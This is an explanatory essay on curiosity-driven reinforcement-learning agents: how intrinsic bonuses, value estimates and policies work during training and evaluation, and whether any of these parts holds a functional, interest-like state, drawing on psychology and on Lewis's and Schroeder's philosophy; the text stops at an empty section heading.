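# Where interest would reside in a curiosity-driven agent: the bonus, the value estimates or the trained policy

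## The parts of a curiosity-driven agent and when each one runs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A reward is a number that scores what happened at one step. In most applications the task supplies it, such as points in a game, or 1 for reaching a target and 0 for everything else. A curiosity-driven agent also generates its own reward when it encounters something new or hard to predict. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, lists Jürgen Schmidhuber's curiosity methods and Richard Sutton's "exploration bonus", both from 1991, among the early versions.

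The extra reward is useful in practice because many tasks give rewards so rarely. In one test in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017), the agent had to find a vest in a set of rooms from the video game Doom. The only reward was 1 for finding the vest, and even a perfect route from the farthest room took about 350 steps. An agent that presses buttons at random will seldom reach the vest, and until it does, it has no reward to learn from. A small reward for each unfamiliar view gives it something to learn from before then.

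A curiosity-driven agent heads for unfamiliar places, and an onlooker might say that it is interested in them. It is harder to say whether any part of the agent has a state that works like interest, and which part that would be. "Interest" here means a functional state, defined by what it does inside the agent. Whether the agent feels anything is a separate, open question. The candidates for where interest resides are the machinery that computes the extra reward, the agent's learned predictions of reward, and the habits of action that training leaves behind. They do different jobs and do not all run at the same time. Designers often turn off the extra-reward machinery before putting the agent to use.

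### Reward, value, policy and update

A reward scores a single step, but the agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A value estimate is a learned prediction of the return from a given situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls, and the two are easy to mix up because both are numbers attached to a situation.

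An example in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) shows how value differs from reward. Three squares lie in a row with a goal after the last one, and entering the goal earns a reward of 1. With γ at 0.9, the step into the goal has a value of 1, the step before it 0.9 and the step before that 0.81, though those earlier steps earn no reward. With γ at 0, only the final step has any value. With γ at 1, every move has the same value because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so it can't use the values to choose a direction.

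Nobody hands the agent these values. It learns them by an update, a small change to its stored numbers or to the parameters of its neural network after each piece of experience. The standard rule, temporal difference learning, is

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s is the situation the agent was in, s′ the one it reached, r the reward on the way and η a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. The bracket holds the surprise: the reward received plus the value of the new situation, minus the value predicted beforehand. Suppose the agent has so far valued a square at 0, steps from it without reward to a square it values at 1, and uses η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The old square's value then rises from 0 to 0.09. Many such visits bring it close to 0.9. In this way value spreads backwards from the place that pays to the places that lead there.

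The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Its relation to the value estimates depends on the kind of agent, and this difference matters later in the report.

A value-based agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a it could take in situation s, and takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, it usually mixes in some random actions. The agent has no separate policy, so it needs the estimates to choose its actions.

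An actor-critic agent learns a policy, called the actor, and a value estimate, called the critic. The actor is usually a network that gives each available action a probability. The critic serves as a baseline during training. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the update makes that action more likely, and if it turns out worse, less likely. The critic is used only for these updates, not when the agent chooses an action.

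"Critic" can also mean the source of reward, which is how Barto uses it. He calls the learned predictor an "adaptive critic" and places it inside the learning agent, with the source of reward outside. On his account, the agent corresponds only to the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward, and the source of reward is another part of the same animal or robot. A curious machine would then compute its own bonus inside itself but outside its learner. From here on, "critic" means only the learned value estimate of an actor-critic agent.

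### Adding the bonus

The extra reward, or intrinsic bonus, enters by addition:

r = r_extrinsic + β × r_intrinsic

The extrinsic reward comes from the task. The intrinsic reward comes from the bonus module, which may count visits, measure prediction errors or gauge novelty in some other way. The weight β scales the bonus. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) tested weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in an agent for Atari games where points are rare, and 0.3 gave the best average score on its hard games. At that weight, a bonus of 0.5 adds 0.15 to the reward. Some designers also shrink the weight during training. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) cuts β by a fixed fraction at every step, so the intrinsic reward dominates early and the extrinsic reward dominates later.

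The rest of the algorithm doesn't have to change, because the temporal difference rule above uses r the same way however it was computed. *MIMEx* (2023) notes that since the bonus alters only the reward function, designers can build and train the part that computes it separately from the policy. Yuan and colleagues did so on a larger scale, with a software library of eight bonus methods that work with almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm. Pathak and colleagues likewise describe their agent as two subsystems, a reward generator and a policy.

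This separation affects where interest could reside, because the bonus module passes on only one number per step, however finely it measures novelty. That number reaches the learner already combined with the task's reward, so the learner cannot determine from a total of 0.15 whether the agent found something new or scored a small point. The value estimates and the policy may come to treat new things differently from profitable ones, but only because the situations look different.

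### One step of training

The agent of Pathak and colleagues is an actor-critic one, and a step of its training goes roughly like this.

1. The agent observes. Its input is the current screen and the three before it, in grey and shrunk to 42 by 42 pixels.
2. It acts. The policy network gives each action a probability, and the agent draws one.
3. It observes the result: a new screen, and an extrinsic reward that is nearly always zero.
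4. The bonus module compares the result with its own prediction. The size of the error is the bonus. The module also learns from the error, so the same event will surprise it less next time.
5. The algorithm adds the bonus to the extrinsic reward and corrects the value estimates.
6. It corrects the policy, making actions that beat the critic's prediction more likely.

A value-based agent follows the same steps, but the fifth and sixth are one operation because changing its value estimates already changes what it will do.

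The bonus comes fourth, after the action, because the module cannot measure how surprising a result is before there is a result. Most systems also collect a long run of experience before they learn from any of it. The library of Yuan and colleagues, for example, monitors the agent as it plays, computes all the bonuses for the run in one batch at the end, and only then trains the bonus module. The agent has therefore chosen every action in the run before the first bonus exists, so a bonus can influence behaviour only in later runs, by changing the parameters that produce the agent's actions.

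*Never Give Up* departs from this. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues run 256 copies of their agent in parallel, and each copy computes its bonus at every step and feeds it into its own network as an input at the next step. They added this input because the bonus depends on what the agent has already seen in the current game, so a network given only the screen could not predict it well. As a side effect, the latest bonus can directly affect the next action, with no learning in between.

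### One step of evaluation

Evaluation means running the trained agent to see how well it does. In each cycle, the agent observes, acts and observes the result, and someone adds the extrinsic reward to a running score. Steps four to six no longer happen, so no bonus enters a sum, no value estimate gets a correction, and the policy's parameters stay the same throughout the run. An agent in this condition is frozen. Its internal state may still change if its network has recurrent connections, which carry a summary of earlier observations through the run, but this memory doesn't change the parameters.

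In an actor-critic agent, the value estimate is usually discarded after training too. López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, use only the actor for evaluation and deployment. Their study is about robots and other controllers that sense the world with a delay, and their agents have no curiosity bonus, but they divide the work between actor and critic in the usual way. The actor receives observations that are up to 16 steps old. The critics learn from the state of the world at the time the actor moved, which the training program recovers from later observations. The actor could not use these critics during a run, because part of their input would not have arrived yet. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) similarly trains one quadrotor drone to chase another using a critic that receives the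 true state of the chase, and the drone then flies without the critic.

A value-based agent needs its value estimates during evaluation because it uses them to choose actions. An actor-critic agent runs without them during evaluation, even though it learns the same kind of estimates from the same sum of rewards.

| Part | Kind of agent | Runs in training? | Helps choose actions? | Present at evaluation? |
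|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus module | Actor-critic | Yes | Only through later updates | Usually not |
| Bonus module | Value-based | Yes | Only through later updates, unless the bonus is also an input | Usually not; yes if the bonus is an input |
| Value estimate | Actor-critic | Yes | No; it only trains the policy | Not needed, and usually absent |
| Value estimate | Value-based | Yes | Yes; the highest estimate wins | Yes |
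| Policy | Actor-critic | Yes, as a network of its own | Yes | Yes |
| Policy | Value-based | Yes, as the rule "take the highest estimate" | Yes | Yes |
| Learning update | Both | Yes | Only later choices | Usually not |

The exception for bonuses that serve as inputs is there because of *Never Give Up*, a value-based agent. Its network takes the bonus as an input, so its evaluation program still computes the bonus but stores nothing for learning. An actor-critic agent could do the same.

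### Scoring without the bonus

According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, designers usually train agents on the sum of the extrinsic reward and the bonus, but measure performance on the extrinsic reward only. This is sensible if the bonus is a means to an end. If the goal is a high score at Pong, it doesn't matter how many novel screens the agent saw along the way.

Leaving the bonus out of the score doesn't change the network, which keeps the parameters it learned by training on the sum of the task reward and the bonus. If the bonus taught the agent to try side passages, the agent will go on trying them during evaluation, even though the bonus no longer counts toward its score.

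The effect shows up in scores. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, report that on games where exploration is easy, agents trained with a bonus keep exploring unnecessarily and do worse than agents trained on the task's reward alone. In *Never Give Up*, a single-policy agent trained on the sum of the task reward and the bonus averaged −9.4 at Pong, while a closely related agent without the bonus averaged 20.9 and a human player 14.6. At Q*bert the agent with the bonus did better, scoring about 685,000 points against 416,000. The Pong score doesn't isolate the lasting effect of training, because this agent still receives its bonus as an input while it plays, so Chen and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that a bonus can affect later behaviour.

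*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that turning β down partway through training affects only the rewards still to come, while bonuses the agent has already collected persist in its value estimates. Further training on the task's reward alone should in time correct those estimates, at least for situations that the agent keeps visiting. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls for bonuses that fade to zero on their own once the agent understands its surroundings, and warns that a bonus that persists may pull the trained policy away from the best one for the task.

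A more thorough remedy is to train two policies. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021), one policy explores to earn the bonus, and a second, trained only on extrinsic reward, is the one evaluated. The second policy learns from experience the first one gathers, so curiosity still determines what data it sees. When the exploring policy was trained on the bonus alone, however, the two policies diverged more, which makes the first policy's experience harder for the second to use.

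### Two doors

We can calculate these differences for an agent in a building with just four rooms. The agent stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to a hall, which leads to a store. The right door leads to a corridor, which leads to a workshop. The agent has entered the hall, the store and the corridor 100 times each, and the workshop 4 times.

The bonus for entering a room is 1/√n, where n is the room's count. This form is standard. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses it with an adjustable constant as the numerator, set to 1 here, and the bonus in *Never Give Up* approximates the same rule for screens that never repeat exactly. At the current counts, entering the hall, the store or the corridor gives a bonus of 1/√100, or 0.1, and entering the workshop gives 1/√4, or 0.5.

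## What would count as interest, and what it means to locate it

An agent that has learned to predict these bonuses will take the right door. At γ = 0.9, that door is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the left door only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Whether the agent is interested in the workshop depends on what interest is, and psychologists and philosophers have not settled on a definition. We draw on several of theirs for a working definition and call a state interest-like if it has an object, influences what the agent does now, fades as the agent learns the object, and does not depend on outside payoff.

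Much of the evidence for these four marks concerns curiosity, which researchers often study separately from interest. The two may be the same. Schmidt and Rotgans (2020), in *Epistemic Curiosity and Situational Interest*, gave 158 schoolboys a questionnaire on each, and a single factor fitted the answers best. A model with two factors worked only if they correlated at 0.99. Similar wording may account for some of this, since one questionnaire had an item on whether the topic seemed fascinating and the other had one on whether it was interesting. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, sees at most a small difference between curiosity and interest. On his account, we call people interested when they only have to keep paying attention, and curious when finding out takes some action.

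### The four marks

Interest has an object. The psychologist Paul Silvia describes it as an emotion that starts with an appraisal, in which a person judges that something is new or complex and that she can understand it. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a detective story, where a room is neat and ordinary except for a splash of dark fluid on one wall. The object of the reader's curiosity is how the fluid got there. She doesn't know the answer, but she can think about the question because she knows what fluids and walls are. Someone who flips through television channels out of boredom has no such object.

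It is less clear how much a creature must understand about its own curiosity. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, defends the view that curiosity is a desire for knowledge for its own sake. She doesn't require a curious creature to think about knowing, which would probably exclude rats and bees. On her account, surprise works as a reward, and a creature gains knowledge by pursuing it. Carruthers makes a similar point by comparing curiosity with hunger. Hunger serves to get nutrients into the body, and nutrients make it go away, but a hungry animal need not think about nutrition. It may just want to eat the thing in front of it. Curiosity can likewise serve knowledge, and end when knowledge arrives, in a creature that has no idea of knowing.

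Carruthers also proposes a mechanism in which the brain produces a signal of ignorance when it fails to recognise a thing or predict an outcome. The signal triggers urges to look, approach or sniff. The brain then forecasts what those actions would bring, and the forecast makes them attractive. As the animal learns, the signal weakens and so do the urges. Carruthers once held that curiosity contains a question, such as "what is that?", but now thinks an animal can be curious without one, because a simple question is either answered or not, while a young rat gets to know a maze gradually.

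Nagel objects that prediction error, which she takes to be the trigger for curiosity in Carruthers's earlier work, doesn't fit many cases. She cites an experiment in which people sat in a room with three kinds of pen. Pens with a red sticker always gave a mild electric shock when clicked, green ones never did, and some yellow ones did. People clicked more yellow pens than red and green together, though no prediction had failed before they clicked. A signal of ignorance fits this case better, because nobody knew what a yellow pen would do.

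On this undemanding view, the object of a machine's state is whatever the state directs the machine's attention or actions towards, and the machine needs no concept of knowledge.

Interest also has to affect behaviour while it lasts. A man can be afraid of dogs while he is asleep, as Carruthers notes, but he feels fear only when he meets one. Active curiosity, like active fear, affects behaviour immediately. Ady and colleagues cite an experiment that put a trivia question beside a lift and the answer in the stairwell, and more people used the stairs. In another, curious participants looked towards where the answer was about to appear. A quantity that affects an agent's behaviour only after further training does not meet this condition, even if it helps to produce a state that does.

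People tend to lose interest in a puzzle once they know the solution. Schmidt and Rotgans tested this with 148 students, using the Mpemba effect, the observation that hot water sometimes freezes faster than cold. One group's curiosity and interest rose when they saw the puzzle and fell after they read an explanation. The other group had read the explanation beforehand, and the puzzle didn't significantly raise either. Rotgans and Schmidt (2014), in *Situational interest and learning*, followed 86 students through a three-hour lesson and also saw interest fall as knowledge grew.

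Ady and colleagues found very little other work that directly tests whether curiosity stops once satisfied. One result seems to suggest that it doesn't, because people who had been curious about one trivia question were more likely to be curious about the next, whether or not they had seen the answer to the first. Ady and colleagues reasonably count this as new curiosity about a new object. The working definition allows both their view that each episode of curiosity is either on or off and Carruthers's view that it fades gradually.

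Some things cannot be learned. Nagel borrows Jürgen Schmidhuber's example of an agent watching a screen of white noise, which has no pattern to discover. A state that kept the agent there forever would not strictly break the rule about fading, because the agent never learns the object. But it would not resemble interest much, since people soon get bored with white noise.

Interest differs from the ordinary pursuit of reward because it doesn't depend on an outside payoff. A rat will keep pressing a lever for the same food, but a question stops being interesting once it is answered. Nagel describes rats that had gone 24 hours without food and still explored fresh bedding before eating, though the food was in plain view. The rats might have been looking for something better to eat, so her octopus example is clearer. Hungry octopuses touched clams more than well-fed ones did, but both explored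 plastic toys equally.

Curiosity can still be useful. Nagel argues that it helps animals learn things that later get them food, and evolution may have favoured it for that reason. The mark requires only that the state would arise even if no food, money or points followed. For a trained agent, the corresponding outside benefit is the extrinsic reward.

### A thermostat, a moth and a rereader

A thermostat in a cold room has a state that responds to something and acts on it at once, without any outside reward. The state is not interest-like, because it ends when the room warms, not when the thermostat learns something. Suppose an engineer builds a thermostat that runs short tests of the heater to find out how fast the room warms, and tests less often as its estimate settles. This one arguably has all four marks, yet most people would not call it interested. The definition is easy to satisfy,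 which is a good reason to use the term "interest-like" rather than "interest".

A moth at a lamp also has an object, acts at once and gets no payoff. If it circles until dawn, it doesn't count as interested, because its response never fades. If it stops after an hour, we can't be sure, because it may have got used to the lamp or may just be tired. A second, different lamp might help settle this, since a moth that had only got used to the first lamp would start circling again, while a tired one would ignore it.

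The hardest case for the definition is a woman who rereads a favourite novel every winter. She seems interested, yet she knows how it ends. Ady and colleagues describe an easier case, a reader who finishes one book and goes straight back to the shop for a different one. A fair test has to name the object of interest in advance, because anyone who can redescribe it afterwards can make almost any behaviour fit. For example, we could say that the rereader has finished with the plot and is now interested in how the author hid the clues, and that this interest will fade too once she has found them all. That may be true of her. But if she knows the book by heart and wants to reread it as much as ever, her state is not interest under the definition but something else, perhaps comfort or affection, and many devoted rereaders would disagree.

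### Momentary and lasting interest

The rereader is a difficult case partly because "interest" can also mean something that lasts for years, such as an interest in detective fiction. Psychologists call the short-lived kind situational interest and the lasting kind individual interest. *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development* (Hidi and Renninger, 2006) describes how the first grows into the second. Something triggers a situational interest, the situation maintains it, an individual interest begins to emerge, and in the last phase it is well developed. An update (Hidi and Renninger, 2026) adds that fluctuations are normal.

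In *Interest Development*, Rotgans and Schmidt object that the model leaves out what triggers a situational interest, what maintaining it involves and how long each phase lasts. They think situational interest can't be maintained, because learning uses it up, so a teacher has to arouse it again each time. They gave 187 primary-school pupils in Singapore four puzzles about light over four weeks. The pupils' lasting interest in science started at 3.43 on a five-point scale and rose by about 0.09 points a week. It rose faster in pupils whose situational interest had increased more in response to the puzzles. In a second study, with 129 pupils, classes that got puzzles gained 0.03 points a week and classes without them lost 0.03. These changes are tiny, and the classes with puzzles also set their own learning goals, so the puzzles may not explain the whole difference.

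Learning thus seems to have opposite effects on the two kinds of interest. It reduces momentary interest, but Rotgans and Schmidt found in *The relation between individual interest and knowledge acquisition* (2017) that lasting interest is a by-product of learning. Lasting interest may also influence momentary interest only briefly. In *How individual interest influences situational interest* (2017), Rotgans and Schmidt detected this influence only at the start of a task.

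The four marks define momentary interest. A lasting interest is better understood as a tendency to enter that state, and the two could be located in different parts of an agent. A tendency to approach unfamiliar rooms could be stored in parameters that never change during a run. Interest in this workshop has to come and go, so it needs something that changes as the agent gets to know the room, such as a visit count, a memory of the run or the parameters themselves. An agent could also have the tendency without being in the state, just as the sleeping man is still afraid of dogs.

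### Role and realizer

The four marks describe what a state does and leave open what it is made of. Philosophers call such a description a functional role, and whatever fits it the realizer. David Lewis explains the difference with a bicycle lock in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966). The role of being unlocked is defined by its typical cause, setting the combination, and its typical effect, the lock opening when gently pulled. Setting the combination lines up the slots in a row of discs inside the lock, which lets it open. The aligned slots fill the role, so for this lock, being unlocked is having the slots aligned.

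Lewis argues that mental states work in the same way, so pain is whatever state has the typical causes and effects of pain. This is a form of functionalism, the doctrine that a mental state's type depends on its role in a system and not on its internal constitution (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). Different internal states could play the same role in different organisms, and none of the four marks restricts interest-like states to brains.

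The lock also shows that something can cause a state without being part of it. The owner's hand unlocks it by setting the combination, but the lock stays unlocked after she takes her hand away. We can test an agent similarly by removing a part and checking whether the state still has its usual effects. If it does, the part was at most a cause of the state. If the state ends, the part may have belonged to it or may only have sustained it, as a foot on the pedal keeps a car moving.

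Real states seldom fit a definition perfectly, and Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, allows for this. He imagines a detective who announces that X, Y and Z committed a murder and tells a long story about what each did. If the story is true only of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, then they are X, Y and Z. If the detective gets a small detail wrong, such as when Y went up to the attic, the names still refer to those three because they come closest to fitting it. But if two trios fit the story equally well, Lewis is inclined to say that the names refer to nobody.

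Both complications could arise in a curiosity-driven agent. A part with three of the four marks might still count as the realizer if that is close enough to the full role and no other part comes closer. If two parts matched the role equally well, then on Lewis's account it would be a mistake to speak of *the* part where interest resides.

### What "where" can mean

Asking where a state resides can mean asking which part computes the relevant quantity, which part carries the state that guides action, or which part explains why the state exists. Thirst shows that these can be different parts.

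Suppose a woman eats a bag of salty crisps. Cells in her brain respond to the concentration of her blood, and in that sense compute how badly she needs water. But the state that guides her is the urge to drink, which turns her attention to the tap and competes with her wish to stay on the sofa. When she drinks, the urge fades within minutes, before most of the water has reached her blood, so the measured need can still be high after the urge has gone. The crisps explain why she became thirsty, but they aren't part of her thirst. Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, and that history can include things that no longer exist.

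For the agent at the two doors, the rule 1/√n computes the bonus from the visit counts. The state that guides action is whatever inclines the agent to the right at the moment of choice, which might be a value estimate or some activity in the policy network. Past training on the bonus explains this inclination. Someone who locates interest in the bonus module could be referring to any of these three roles, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. Some theories connect them, such as the reward theory of desire, which ties what a creature wants to what its reward system treats as a reward. The guiding state may also belong to the whole agent rather than to any single part.

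If an engineer deleted the visit counts after training, the agent could no longer compute novelty. It might still take the right door, partly because the counts had influenced its training.

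## The case for the bonus computation

The visit counts are the only part of the two-door agent that tracks how familiar each room is. An agent that plays video games can't rely on simple counts, because it rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so its bonus module usually uses neural networks to estimate familiarity. This module is a natural first place to look for interest because it is the part that responds to novelty.

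### Two ways to measure novelty

Pathak and colleagues built an agent whose bonus is the error of a network that predicts the result of each action. The simplest such network would predict every pixel of the next screen. They rejected this design because of cases like leaves moving in a breeze. No model could predict where each leaf would be, so the agent would stay curious about the leaves forever, even though they don't affect it.

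Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module therefore reduces each screen to a list of numbers, called features, and predicts those. Two networks learn together. The inverse model receives the features of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. Learning to guess well makes the features keep whatever the agent's actions change, and gives them no reason to keep the leaves. The forward model receives the current features and the action, and predicts the next features. The bonus is

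r_intrinsic = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ(s′) stands for the features of the screen the agent reached, φ̂(s′) for the forward model's prediction, and η here for a constant that scales the bonus. The double bars mean that we square the error in each feature and add up the results. If the model predicted 0.2 and 0.7 and the features turned out to be 0.6 and 0.4, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.09. They add up to 0.25, so with η at 1 the bonus is 0.125.

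Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, don't predict the future at all. They give one network random parameters and never change them. For any screen x, this target network outputs a list of numbers f(x), which mean nothing but are always the same for the same screen. A second network, the predictor, learns to copy the target on the screens the agent meets, and its output is f̂(x). The bonus is the error in the copy:

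r_intrinsic = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor copies well on screens like those it has trained on and badly on others. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had seen, the smaller its error on new images of that digit. They also tracked the bonus in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The bonus jumped when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, and it had a large spike when the agent first handled a torch.

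Random network distillation could produce the same bonuses as the visit counts in the building with two doors, 0.5 for the workshop and 0.1 for each of the other rooms. Suppose the target network outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for the workshop, and the predictor outputs 0.4 and 0.7 after only four visits. Both errors are 0.5, so the bonus, which is the sum of the squared errors, is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. For the hall, errors of 0.3 and 0.1 would give 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module would differ slightly, because its error is for a step, such as walking from the corridor into the workshop, rather than for the workshop itself.

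The bonus resembles interest in several ways. It responds to a particular room and falls with repeated visits. Under the count rule, the workshop's bonus drops to 0.2 after 25 visits and 0.1 after 100. It also doesn't depend on finding anything useful there. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on the bonus alone, the agents picked up points when this led to new rooms, but had no incentive to continue once the actions became repetitive. On the face of it, though, the bonus doesn't influence what the agent does now.

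### From wanting to the bonus module

Someone who locates interest in the bonus module could argue as follows.

1. Being interested in something includes wanting to learn about it for its own sake.
2. To want something is to have a learning system that treats it, as represented, as a reward.
3. In a curiosity-driven agent, the bonus module is what treats learning something new as a reward.
4. So the wanting that belongs to interest lies in the bonus module.

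The claim about interest is the least controversial. A student who reads about tides only to pass an exam wants to learn about them, but we wouldn't call her interested in them. The claim also fits Nagel's view that curiosity is a desire for knowledge for its own sake.

The claim about wanting is the reward theory of desire, which the philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the theory holds that a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, repeated in Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024), an inexperienced dancer named Juan steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with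 a signal that makes him more likely to step that way again, he wanted the smile, or perhaps the approval behind it.

Two thought experiments seem to count against the more common theory of desire, which defines it by action rather than by learning. On that theory, a woman wants tea if she is disposed to do what she thinks will get her tea. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition to act, yet it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, uses Galen Strawson's case of the Weather Watchers, creatures that can't move at all but are delighted by sunshine and saddened by storms. They seem to have desires without being disposed to do anything.

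Schroeder's main evidence is that the brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, produce a learning signal and also help to cause action and pleasure. He concludes that desire is this learning and that action and pleasure are its usual effects. Chemists reason similarly when they identify water with H₂O because that composition explains why water is clear and drinkable.

A machine could have desires in this sense without feelings or a body. Tan applies the theory to actor-critic agents and concludes that we can plausibly attribute desires to them. In the two-door agent, the workshop's bonus changes the agent's parameters, which looks like the kind of process the theory describes. But this shows only that the module rewards entering a room with a low count, while the argument works only if the module rewards learning.

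### Does the bonus reward learning?

A large prediction error doesn't guarantee that the agent is about to learn anything. Burda and colleagues list four causes of error: too few similar training examples, random outcomes, a network that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and training that went badly. Error is a good sign of novelty only when it comes from too few examples. Randomness can leave an agent that is rewarded for its errors stuck in front of white noise.

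Random network distillation largely avoids this problem, because its target network always produces the same output for the same screen. But its predictor learns to copy a random network, which doesn't help anyone understand the game. Burda and colleagues note that a network learning to output zero for every screen can also supply a workable bonus. So the learning that shrinks the bonus may have little to do with the agent's world, although it usually accompanies learning about that world.

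Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, tested the link between bonuses and learning with an imaginary machine. The machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. In inspection mode, the display shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then goes blank. In play mode, the display doesn't show this, but after startup it keeps responding to button presses with a digit determined by the button and a colour determined by a coin flip. The agent knows these rules from the beginning, so it learns nothing from playing with the display. It can detect the alarm in both modes.

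Inspection is the better way to learn. An agent that inspects knows the rules and can simulate the chance events itself, so it can reproduce what it would have seen in play mode, but an agent that plays can't reproduce the answer it would have got from inspecting. If the alarm hasn't rung after a million steps, it may still ring later or never ring. Any rule the agent uses to guess will be wrong at least half the time for some possible delay or for the case of no alarm. Viteri and colleagues define better exploration by this asymmetry. One policy explores better than another if its record can be used to reproduce the other's, but not the other way round.

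They then worked out which mode a perfect maximizer of each reward would choose. With a count bonus, it plays whenever the bonuses are totaled over 64 steps or more. The bonus is 1/√(n + 1) for an observation the agent has made n times before, and there are four possible observations. An inspecting agent sees almost nothing but zeros after startup, so its bonuses over 64 steps add up to about 15 or 16. A playing agent keeps the display busy, which spreads its observations more evenly and earns it about 23.

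An agent that maximizes prediction error also chooses to play. The two modes are equally surprising at startup. After that, the inspecting agent's display stays blank, while the playing agent's display keeps showing new fair coin flips, which never become easier to predict. An agent rewarded for empowerment, which is how much its actions can affect what it later observes, also plays, because only play mode lets it change the digits.

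Rewards for changes in belief do better. Information gain measures how far an observation shifts the agent's probabilities for the possible worlds, and the Brier reward adds up the squares of those shifts. Both favour inspection when the agent adds up its rewards over any finite number of steps or discounts later ones. If it adds them up forever without a discount, all policies tie, because the playing agent also becomes nearly certain eventually, once a long silence has made a later alarm very unlikely.

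Even rewarding changes in belief doesn't always lead an agent to learn as much as it can. In another example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or three of them one after another and never the fourth. One possible reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities. Each bit learned separately adds 1, so an agent maximizing this reward chooses three separate bits, for a total of 3, over all four at once, which would give only 1.875.

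These results describe perfect maximizers, not trained networks. An agent in training might try inspection by accident, and its training history might contain evidence that its final policy would not collect. Viteri and colleagues also don't analyse the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or random network distillation. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module would probably filter out the colours, since the agent doesn't control them. But the agent doesn't control whether the alarm will ring either, so the module would probably give little reward for inspection. With random network distillation, the prediction error for all four observations would soon fall, leaving very little reward in either mode.

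Still, the alarm is a serious problem for the claim that bonus modules reward learning. A defender could reply that human curiosity goes wrong too, as when someone spends an evening on a puzzle that teaches her nothing, but she probably expected to learn something or enjoy the challenge. The perfect maximizer of prediction error knows exactly how the display works and chooses it anyway. If the reward theory is right, this agent wants surprise. The argument works better for an agent that gets a bonus for information gain, but most agents in this literature don't.

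### When the bonus module is off

Designers often turn off the bonus module before evaluation, so it matters what the reward theory implies about a desire whose reward system has stopped running. The theory already covers desires during sleep. A man can want his team to win the league while he is asleep, just as he can still be afraid of dogs. Philosophers call this a standing desire, in contrast to an occurrent desire, which is currently active. Pober explains Schroeder's account by comparing the standing desire to a light bulb, which is there whether or not it is lit, and thinking of the desired thing to the switch.

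Whether the agent still desires novelty depends on how the engineer turns the module off. If she pauses training overnight and will resume it in the morning, the agent still has the module and keeps its standing desire, as a sleeper does. If she copies only the policy to another machine, the copy lacks the module and has no desire for novelty at all. She could also leave the module running but block its effect on the agent's parameters. The theory's defenders might disagree with one another about this case. The encyclopedia's version requires representations that drive learning, and here they don't drive any. Tan requires only a signal with the potential to cause learning.

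The copied policy is an awkward case for Schroeder's theory, which implies that it no longer wants anything even though it still takes the right door. A defender could compare it to the man with the radios, who has the habit without the desire. The theory also implies that something unable to move or feel could have desires, as long as it could represent and learn in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that this is likely to seem outlandish, and cites Bratman, Brook and Latham for versions of the criticism. Schroeder can reply that our first ideas about desire may be wrong, as people's first ideas about water often were.

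This reply is less convincing for agents than for people. Severe Parkinson's disease kills dopamine cells in the reward system, and Tan notes that patients can end up completely paralysed. So in people, the system that drives learning also helps to produce action from moment to moment, which makes it plausible to treat that system as the common source of everything we associate with desire. But an actor-critic agent can keep acting without interruption when its bonus module is removed, because the module only drives learning. Schroeder's main evidence for identifying desire with the reward system therefore doesn't apply to such an agent.

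Some philosophers prefer a holistic theory, on which a desire is any state that plays enough of the roles we associate with desire, such as causing action, directing attention and bringing pleasure. The bonus module would be a poor candidate for a desire on that theory too.

### What reward does to a learner

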